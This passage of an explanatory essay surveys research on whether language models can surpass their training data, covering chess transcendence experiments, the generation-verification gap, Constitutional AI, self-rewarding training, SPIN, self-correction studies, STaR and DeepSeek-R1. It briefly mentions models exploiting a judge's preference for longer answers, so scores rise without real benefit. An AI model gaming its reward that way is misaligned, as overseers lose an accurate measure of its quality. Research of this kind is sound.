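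A model can have an ability without showing it. A model that predicts text accurately still reproduces the mistakes the text's authors would likely make, so its ability beyond theirs shows in its output only where the text is reliable, as in honest reports of experiments, or where someone finds another way to elicit it.

Yudkowsky overstated part of his case when he called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. A reader objected in the comments that the task of being human doesn't stop at human ability either, since more intelligent people do better at it. The same reader complained that the title is about what trained models are, while the argument is only about the task that trains them. By that reader's account, Yudkowsky retreated in the discussion to the weaker claim that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task. That claim is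 still enough to answer the view that the objective stops rewarding improvement at the human level.

### Asking for someone wiser

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever answered that you could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

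He argues that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that has learned how people's characteristics affect what they write should then be able to extrapolate to what someone with an unseen combination of characteristics would write, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Training never checks this extrapolation, because a real person wrote every token of the human text. The web also has many passages that claim to give the words of a genius, but novelists, journalists and advertisers of ordinary ability wrote most of them, so a faithful predictor asked for a genius's answer may well produce what ordinary people think a genius sounds like. Sutskever's method works only if the model has learned to represent ability separately from its outward signs in text, and can extend that ability beyond anything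 in its data. Sutskever sounded less confident about such extrapolation in a later interview with Patel in 2025, where he suggested that inadequate generalisation could help explain why models do better on evaluations than in real use.

### People and models at guessing the next token

By 2022, models were better than people at predicting the next token of a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the most likely next token in random passages of web text, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took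 about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

The players hadn't studied how the software splits text into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage with two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by a small model, and gave the probability that a particular one was real. The loss the researchers estimated from these answers was worse than that of GPT-2-small, a model from 2019. However, players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to follow. The researchers think people's poor calibration explains part of the result.

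Shlegeris and colleagues note that people wrote more coherently than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting text. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to give sensible probabilities to all of them, which depend partly on features of the text that no reader would care about. So a model can pass people at prediction long before it writes as well as they do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model that predicts better than people may still be poor at planning, and suggests that models may predict better partly because they store more general knowledge.

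### Knowing what all the authors know

A model's greater knowledge complicates the comparison with individual authors. But because no author knows what all authors know, it also gives reason to doubt that a model is limited to the ability of any one of them. A small example shows the one condition under which a model can benefit from this.

Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90% of the time in their own subject and 10% of the time in the other's. On an exam with equal parts law and chemistry, each scores 50%. Now suppose a model learns to predict their writing perfectly. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the chemist wrote 90% of the text about chemistry, the model is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the time in each subject, so it beats both authors on the exam. If each wrote half the text on each subject, the model scores 50%, the same as either author.

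Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove a general form of this condition for two experts, a and b. If r is how well an expert does on a question and g is the share of the text on that question that comes from that expert, a model can beat both experts only if

average of (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) > 0

People who are better at answering a question must tend to write more of the text about it. In the example, the average is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

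One study tested whether a model could know more than the experts whose writing it learned from. The researchers replaced the people, places and things in a large network of real facts with fictional names, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts each held correct beliefs about 1% or 10% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest, and GPT-2 learned from paragraphs they wrote. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model answered nearly every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts strayed further outside their fields.

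The web probably meets this condition better for some subjects than for others. Few people write about the tax treatment of pension funds unless they know something about it, but many people write about diets without knowing much about them.

But the model in the example scores 82% in law, which is worse than the lawyer. It needs more than breadth to beat the best author at a single skill.

### Chess players below a rating cap

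Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this harder case in *Transcendence*. They say a model *transcends* its sources if it earns a higher average reward on a test than any of the experts who produced its training data.

They first prove that plain imitation can't do this when every expert contributes equally to the data on every question. With k experts and unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss learns the average of their probabilities:

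f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

The expected reward of an average of probabilities is the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average can't be higher than its largest member. So a model that samples from what it has learned never beats the best expert. (The model that learned from the lawyer and the chemist escapes this result because their shares of the text differed between subjects.)

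The result changes with the temperature τ, a setting developers choose when they generate text. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As τ approaches zero, it always picks the most probable option, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the majority's choice earns a higher reward than the best expert, the model achieves transcendence at some low enough temperature.

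They tested this on chess games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the text of the games one character at a time. The models had 50 million parameters and received no board, no rules and no player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

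At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the strongest player it learned from, a lead that normally means scoring well over 90% of the available points. Neither model exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1, and the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature.

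Zhang and colleagues then used Stockfish to examine where the gain came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the improvement was more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder differently, so the model gives each blunder little probability and avoids most of them when it picks the most probable move.

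They explain the failure at 1500 by arguing that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. That measurement mainly covers openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once in the data. A model this small, playing from the text of the moves alone, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. The first two models stopped at about the same level despite their different caps, as they would under such a limit.

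The experiment doesn't test Sutskever's proposal. The models never saw ratings, so nobody could ask one of them to play like a grandmaster.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose that 40% of writers answer a question correctly and 10% give each of six different wrong answers. A model that imitates them faithfully is right 40% of the time. Lowering its sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 98%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it is always right. This works without telling the model which answer is correct, because the writers' errors are spread over six answers and the correct answer is therefore the most common.

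This model beats every writer if each of them gets a random 40% of such questions right, but it only matches the best writers if the same 40% of writers are right every time.

Now suppose that 45% of writers share one wrong answer, 40% are right, and the remaining 15% divide evenly among five other errors. A model that gives each answer as often as the writers do, at a temperature of 1, is right 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 44% at a temperature of 0.5, 38% at 0.25 and 24% at 0.1, and it is never right if it always gives its most probable answer. Lowering the temperature at first raises accuracy slightly by removing the scattered errors, but lowering it further replaces the right answer with the shared wrong one.

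Averaging can remove errors that people make independently, but not errors they share. It worked in Abreu and colleagues' invented world, where they gave each expert errors at random. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. In that case averaging doesn't help, and the model's accuracy depends on better-informed people having written more of the text.

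Open-ended writing is even less favourable, because good answers often differ from one another. If a fifth of writers begin an essay with the same stock sentence and the rest each write their own opening, some of them excellent, the stock sentence is by far the most probable opening. A low temperature would reduce spelling mistakes and factual errors, but it would also remove nearly everything original. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped language models on SQuAD, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages, but those questions have short answers that are either right or wrong. They describe their chess result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

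### Conclusions that no author drew

A model might surpass any single author by combining what different authors know. Suppose one author writes that a certain person founded a company, and another, who doesn't know about the company, writes where that person was born. Neither author can say where the company's founder was born, but a model trained on both texts might infer it.

Abreu and colleagues built questions of this kind from their fictional facts. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples that lay within one expert's knowledge. They then asked two-step questions that no expert could answer. The model reproduced nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple associations. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score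 to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, it scored above 60%. Once the model has written the founder's name, each remaining step is a question that some expert could have answered.

This is a small version of what Kepler did with Brahe's tables. But Kepler had to work out what kind of inference to make, whereas the model had seen tens of thousands of examples of exactly that kind. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", which means learning a skill that none of the sources had.

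### Imitating someone who learns

People acquire new skills and concepts over years, and their writing shows the results more than the process. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model can't pick up this kind of learning by imitating its results. He imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it predict the next moves. It may play much as the other network did at a given stage. But that network improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads.

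Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do it, because it could consider every possible program, including the other network's learning algorithm. A trained transformer covers a far narrower range of programs. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate him spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

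One reader replied that a model can write notes to itself. Its text feeds back into its input, so later passes can build on earlier ones and the model can work through more steps than fit into a single pass. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, it first needs to understand matrices, but on every pass it has to make sense of the whole subject from scratch with a fixed number of layers. Any notes it writes are more text that it has to interpret in the same way. A human student, by contrast, changes as she studies, and in a few weeks she can understand sentences that meant nothing to her before.

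The reader agreed that current models would fail this test but thought further training could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly. Another reader argued that the obstacle is the fixed depth of transformers, whatever their training objective. If so, the limit Byrnes found comes from the transformer architecture rather than from imitation.

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so his prediction is untested. He also proposed an easier test: train a model on the record of a learning program, cut off well before the program reaches its best performance, and see whether the model keeps improving past that point. A reader who had offered a published result as a counterexample conceded that its graph didn't show such improvement. These exchanges make Byrnes's position look plausible for models with frozen weights, but they don't settle how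 much a model can learn from its own notes.

Developers can keep updating a model's weights by retraining it on new text, whether written by the model or by anyone else. Byrnes accepts that some such system might work, but says the continual learning would then come from the procedure that gathers the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. That distinction matters little to someone who only wants a better model, but the procedure still needs a way to select which new text to train on.

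### What remains of the ceiling

The chess models show that an imitator can be better than the people it learned from. But prediction alone doesn't train a model to favor the truth over a mistake that most of its sources share. The gain can also disappear without any obvious shared mistake, as it did for the model with the 1500 cap.

The predictive view partly holds for undiscovered facts, since a model could in principle forecast an experiment's result better than the scientists who ran it. But someone would still have to run the experiment to confirm the forecast.

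This view offers little help with the shortage of text. If a model's predictions work like a vote among writers, another million pages from people with the same habits and misconceptions would change almost nothing, but fewer pages from people who know different things could help a good deal.

This argument also doesn't answer the objection about human raters. Pretraining needs no raters because it doesn't involve judging which answer is better. But when the better answer is less common, sampling at a low temperature makes it even rarer, so the developer needs another way to identify it.

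## The case that a model can judge its own text

Asking a model to judge its own answers might reveal a good one that isn't the most common. People who can't recall a name often recognise it in a list, and a model might likewise recognise a good answer that it seldom produces. If so, it could supply the reward that open-ended text lacks.

Judging may be easier than producing, for reasons that vary by task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computation, facts and taste. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving it. To check a fact, a model only has to choose between true and false, but to state it, the model must find the answer among everything it could write. In matters of taste, some models have preferred a stronger model's text to their own.

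### Measuring the gap

The advantage of judging over producing is called the generation-verification gap, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give it an exact definition. Let u(x,y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and J(f) the average quality of a model f's answers. The model also grades each of its answers, and a rule w turns the grade into a weight. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution:

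f_w(y|x) = f(y|x) · w(grade of y) / Z(x)

gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

If w is exp(grade/β), this is the earlier formula for training with a reward and a KL penalty, with the model's own grade as the reward. Song and colleagues mostly used a simpler rule that keeps only answers graded above a threshold.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It then accepts 50% of all its answers, made up of 32% that are right and 18% that are wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 24 points. If the model also accepted 80% of its wrong answers, the gap would be zero. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance of the judge's weight w and the answer's quality u, divided by the average of w, so a judge helps only if it gives better answers more weight.

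A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

They measured the gap before retraining because retraining can raise scores for other reasons. Two of their models improved by more than the gap after one round of retraining, but only because the models had learned to put answers in the required format.

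### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues tested pretrained models that had received no further training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and graded each answer once. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder MATH collection, small models such as Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly every grading method, although they solved some of the problems. The size cut-off isn't sharp, since the smallest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 3.4 points under one method. When models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used for pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

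The gains were modest. In the same table, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each method, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. The models also scored their own answers generously, most often giving ten out of ten.

When different models served as writer and judge, a larger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it. A strong writer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge has to improve along with the writer.

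On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from this approach, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, because they couldn't carry out the check.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, even though Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, and that judging its own answers adds little in either case.

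Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and this gap usually closed with more training. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to state a fact sooner than the ability to confirm it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real records from 2002 to 2024. For older or less widely reported events, they could sometimes recognise a basketball score or share price that they couldn't produce.

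The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, which include the errors those models find most plausible. A model also can't select an answer it never writes. If it writes the right answer 1% of the time and judges with 90% accuracy, selection raises its accuracy only to about 8%.

Recognition can also remain out of date after retraining, which matters when training is repeated. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A model in that state would accept an outdated essay if it were used as a judge.

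All these measurements need an answer key, because nobody can compute J without the true quality u. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a positive gap on three datasets using a majority vote instead of a judge, but voting doesn't work for essays because independently written essays don't match. Developers therefore assume the gap for essays, and the support for it comes from training models on their own verdicts and asking someone else whether the results improved.

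### Constitutional AI

In an early attempt, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

The researchers began with a model they had trained on human feedback to be helpful. It also helped with harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite the answer to remove it. They repeated this four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

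Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose between them according to a principle. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as labels to train a reward model, then followed the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a variant, the judging model wrote out its reasoning before it chose. Its probabilities were then almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

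The training still used a lot of human material. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model generated another 140,335. The reward model was trained on 182,831 harm comparisons made by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

Bai and colleagues scored each round of rewriting with reward models trained on human comparisons. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. On inspection, the first revision had removed most of the harm. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them out made no noticeable difference for large models. Evidently, the models could already write less harmful answers and mainly needed an instruction to do so.

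Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation and rated the one trained on model verdicts as more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. This is better evidence than a model's score, but the crowdworkers' instructions favoured the new method. The researchers told them to prefer refusals that gave reasons, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasive refusals.

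Harm is also a convenient subject for a model judge because people have written a great deal about what is cruel, illegal or dangerous, so a model can learn the standard from pretraining. Applying this standard consistently is very useful, but it doesn't require the judge to recognise when writing is better than anything people have produced.

### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University argue that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, which a reward model fixed at the level of its human data can't give. They therefore used the same model to write responses and judge them, so that its judging could improve during training too.

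The researchers made the round 1 model by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grades and the reasons for them, and the researchers kept only the examples whose grades agreed with human rankings.

In each later round, a separate model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. The model in training then graded each answer out of five for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to each prompt formed a pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Training on the first 3,964 pairs produced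 the round 2 model, which then wrote and graded the answers that formed 6,942 pairs for round 3.

The training also relied on outside judgement in less obvious ways. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained on proprietary data, wrote the new prompts, although an appendix shows that the model in training could do this itself. The researchers decided when to stop each round by having Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare answers from successive checkpoints.

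| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (round 1 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 judged the model the winner roughly twice as often as before. The model's average score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, rose from 8.55 to 9.10 out of ten for a group of categories that includes writing, roleplay and the humanities. The model's judging also improved, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped, but most of that improvement came from grading examples that people had filtered, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training that followed added three percentage points.

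The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers higher. If the judges used in training and testing both do this, the score can rise without any benefit to a reader. Using a different model for the final test only partly solves this, because both models learned from similar text and similar human preferences. On the tests in the table that have answer keys, the model got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training prompts that had little to do with such tests. They also think the method mainly helps a model use what it has already learned.

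To check GPT-4's verdicts, three of the researchers compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with those of a model fine-tuned only on the human conversations, without knowing which was which. Models from later rounds won by larger margins, so the gain is unlikely to be only an artifact of GPT-4's judging. But the test was small, and the judges had a stake in the outcome. It also shows improvement over a fairly weak model rather than over good human writers.

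Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds of training and expected the gains to level off. Song and colleagues tested models on GSM8K and found that, when the models trained repeatedly on their own verdicts, the gap between how well they judged answers and how well they produced them fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at about the same rate for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

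### SPIN: telling model answers from reference answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, present SPIN, a method that avoids grading. It starts with prompts and reference answers, supposedly written by people. The current model answers the same prompts. Training then teaches a new version to tell the two apart by making the reference answer more likely and the current model's answer less likely. The new version writes the answers for the next round.

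Write pₜ for the current model, p for the new one, y for the reference answer and y′ for the model's answer. Training lowers the average of

log(1 + exp(−λ·[log(p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)) − log(p(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x))]))

As p shifts probability from y′ to y, the bracketed term grows and the loss falls. Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but SPIN always treats the reference answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better.

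That is why SPIN can't get past its reference data. Under ideal conditions, the next model is

pₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ pₜ(y|x) · (p_data(y|x)/pₜ(y|x))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the reference answers. Suppose the references give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model starts at 40% for A. With λ = 2, A's share rises to 56%, then 63%, then 67%, and approaches 70%. Once the model matches the references, the ratio equals one and nothing changes, because no difference is left to detect. It makes no difference to the calculation if B is the better answer. Chen and colleagues say themselves that a fixed target imposes a ceiling, and suggest a changing target as future work.

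In their experiments, the 50,000 prompts and target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's models. The model being trained, which had seven billion parameters, was therefore learning to resemble a stronger model rather than human writing.

The gains are real, however, and they don't depend on a model judge. The average score on six benchmarks with answer keys rose from 58.1 to 60.8 after one round, then to 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. The GSM8K score rose from 26.8% to 39.0%. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection lowered the average to 57.2. SPIN got more out of data the model had already seen, and its shrinking gains are consistent with a model approaching a fixed target.

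### Later versions

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model grades its own gradings as well as its answers. This is meant to improve the model's judging as it learns to write, so that it doesn't learn to exploit a fixed judge. The method also counteracts the preference for longer answers. But the same model makes both judgements, so an error of taste that affects its grades could also affect how it grades those grades.

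*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) stays with general instructions. As its title indicates, it tries to make the different rewards inside one model agree. One of its prompts instructs the judge to pick the better of two answers by helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore length. Agreement is desirable, but the rewards can agree and still be wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge single steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers, which moves the method from open-ended writing towards problems with known answers.

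*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simpler reward than a written verdict. Its reward is log π(y|x), the log of the probability the model already gives its answer. Using this reward in the formula with the KL penalty raises π to the power 1 + 1/β. This sharpens the model just as a lower sampling temperature does, and it reinforces shared mistakes too.

### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

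*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early challenge to the assumption that models can judge their own work. The study had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it changed wrong answers to right ones.

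Earlier work had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. It improved even more on a multiple-choice test, where learning that an answer is wrong rules out one option.

Huang and colleagues also tested a task closer to ordinary writing, producing a passage that includes a long list of given concepts. Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%, but their first prompt was less clear about the requirements than their later request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

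Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the review prompt. When asked to report any serious problems it found, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K after one round. When simply asked to verify the answer, it scored 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. So the experiment shows that these models gained nothing from reviewing their reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that review necessarily does harm.

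Song and colleagues nevertheless found positive gaps on the same kind of problem. One explanation is that a model can select among answers with less accurate judgment than it needs to revise them. For example, a model might be right 95.5% of the time and, on review, object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If it discards the answers it objects to, 97.9% of the rest are right. If it rewrites them instead, and half the rewrites are right, its accuracy falls to 92.1%. Because most of its answers were right to begin with, it spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, even though it objects to a smaller share of the right ones.

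Later training made models better at revision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents SCoRe, a training method that produced a model whose accuracy on MATH rose 4.4 points between its first attempt and its second. The model corrected 14.5% of its mistakes, compared with 9.5% for the original model. The larger change was in the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The objection in its 2023 form no longer holds for mathematics. But mathematics has answer keys, and essays have nothing comparable to show when a paragraph should have been left as it was.

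*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of verbal feedback, still describes self-criticism as circular. Self-criticism tends to fail when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and a separately trained critic has improved reasoning, which suggests that the quality of the criticism is the main limit. Tayal and colleagues add that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks. This is surely right for facts the model never learned. But experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest that a model that has half learned a date might reject a false one in its own essay without being able to supply the true one. It could then delete the claim, but it would have to look up the correct date.

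## The case that checkable tasks are enough

Developers made models better at revising their mathematical work by training them against answer keys. One conclusion is that open-ended text doesn't need its own reward. On this view, developers should train models wherever a program can check the result, turn more kinds of work into checkable tasks, and expect general skill to improve as a result. A model that learned to reason carefully about proofs and code would then also write better essays and research plans, even if nobody had scored its writing.

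### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out an early form of the method. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They gave a few worked examples to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They kept only the attempts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to make the next round of attempts.

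This is roughly the earlier rule for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong attempts contribute nothing, so progress stops once the model solves no new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had failed, and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided.

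On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method raised accuracy from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 72.5%. Fine-tuning on the answers without any reasoning gave 60.0% for the same model and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger. On the GSM8K maths problems, the method raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%. It needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak for it to work even on addition.

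Training checked only the last line against the answer key, but the reasoning seems to have improved too. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. The test was small, but the view that checkable tasks are enough depends on this kind of side effect.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of its attempts, always reaching the right answer when it does, and guesses on the rest. With five options, it is right 44% of the time. Training keeps the correct attempts, but about a third of them are lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, more than half are. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from bad reasoning, and in arithmetic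 the steps the model learned to write drifted into nonsense.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first trained R1-Zero directly from the pretrained model, without any human demonstrations of reasoning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes, fixed rules computed the whole reward. One part depended on whether the final answer matched the key or the code ran correctly, and the other on whether the model put its reasoning in the required format.

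The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage replaces the reward in the update for every token of the answer, with limits on how far the policy can move. If only correctness counts and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

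The first version of the paper reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. This training included no worked solutions to such problems, although the model's pretraining text surely contained many.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. After that round of reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples, some unrelated to reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models trained on preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek used checkable rewards to improve reasoning, and human examples and preferences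 for much of the rest.

### The verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (2025) turns this experience into a general prediction. Wei, the first author of the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every solvable task that is easy to check. He calls this "verifier's law", though it's a rule of thumb because there is no unit for measuring how checkable a task is. He also notes that checking isn't always easier than doing, since checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

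*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Wei's essay, lists Wei's five conditions for a task to be easy to check. These conditions apply quite differently to a software patch, an essay, and a proof written in Lean, a programming language whose kernel checks each proof mechanically.

| Condition | Proof in Lean | Software patch | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an objective right and wrong | Yes | For whatever the tests cover | Only for some facts |
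| One check takes seconds | Yes, for short proofs | Often | No, someone has to read it |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers or a model judge |
| The verdict follows true quality closely | For correctness, if the formal statement is right | As closely as the tests allow | Readers disagree |
| The score has degrees | No, it is accept or reject | Yes, the share of tests passed | Yes, but the ratings are noisy |

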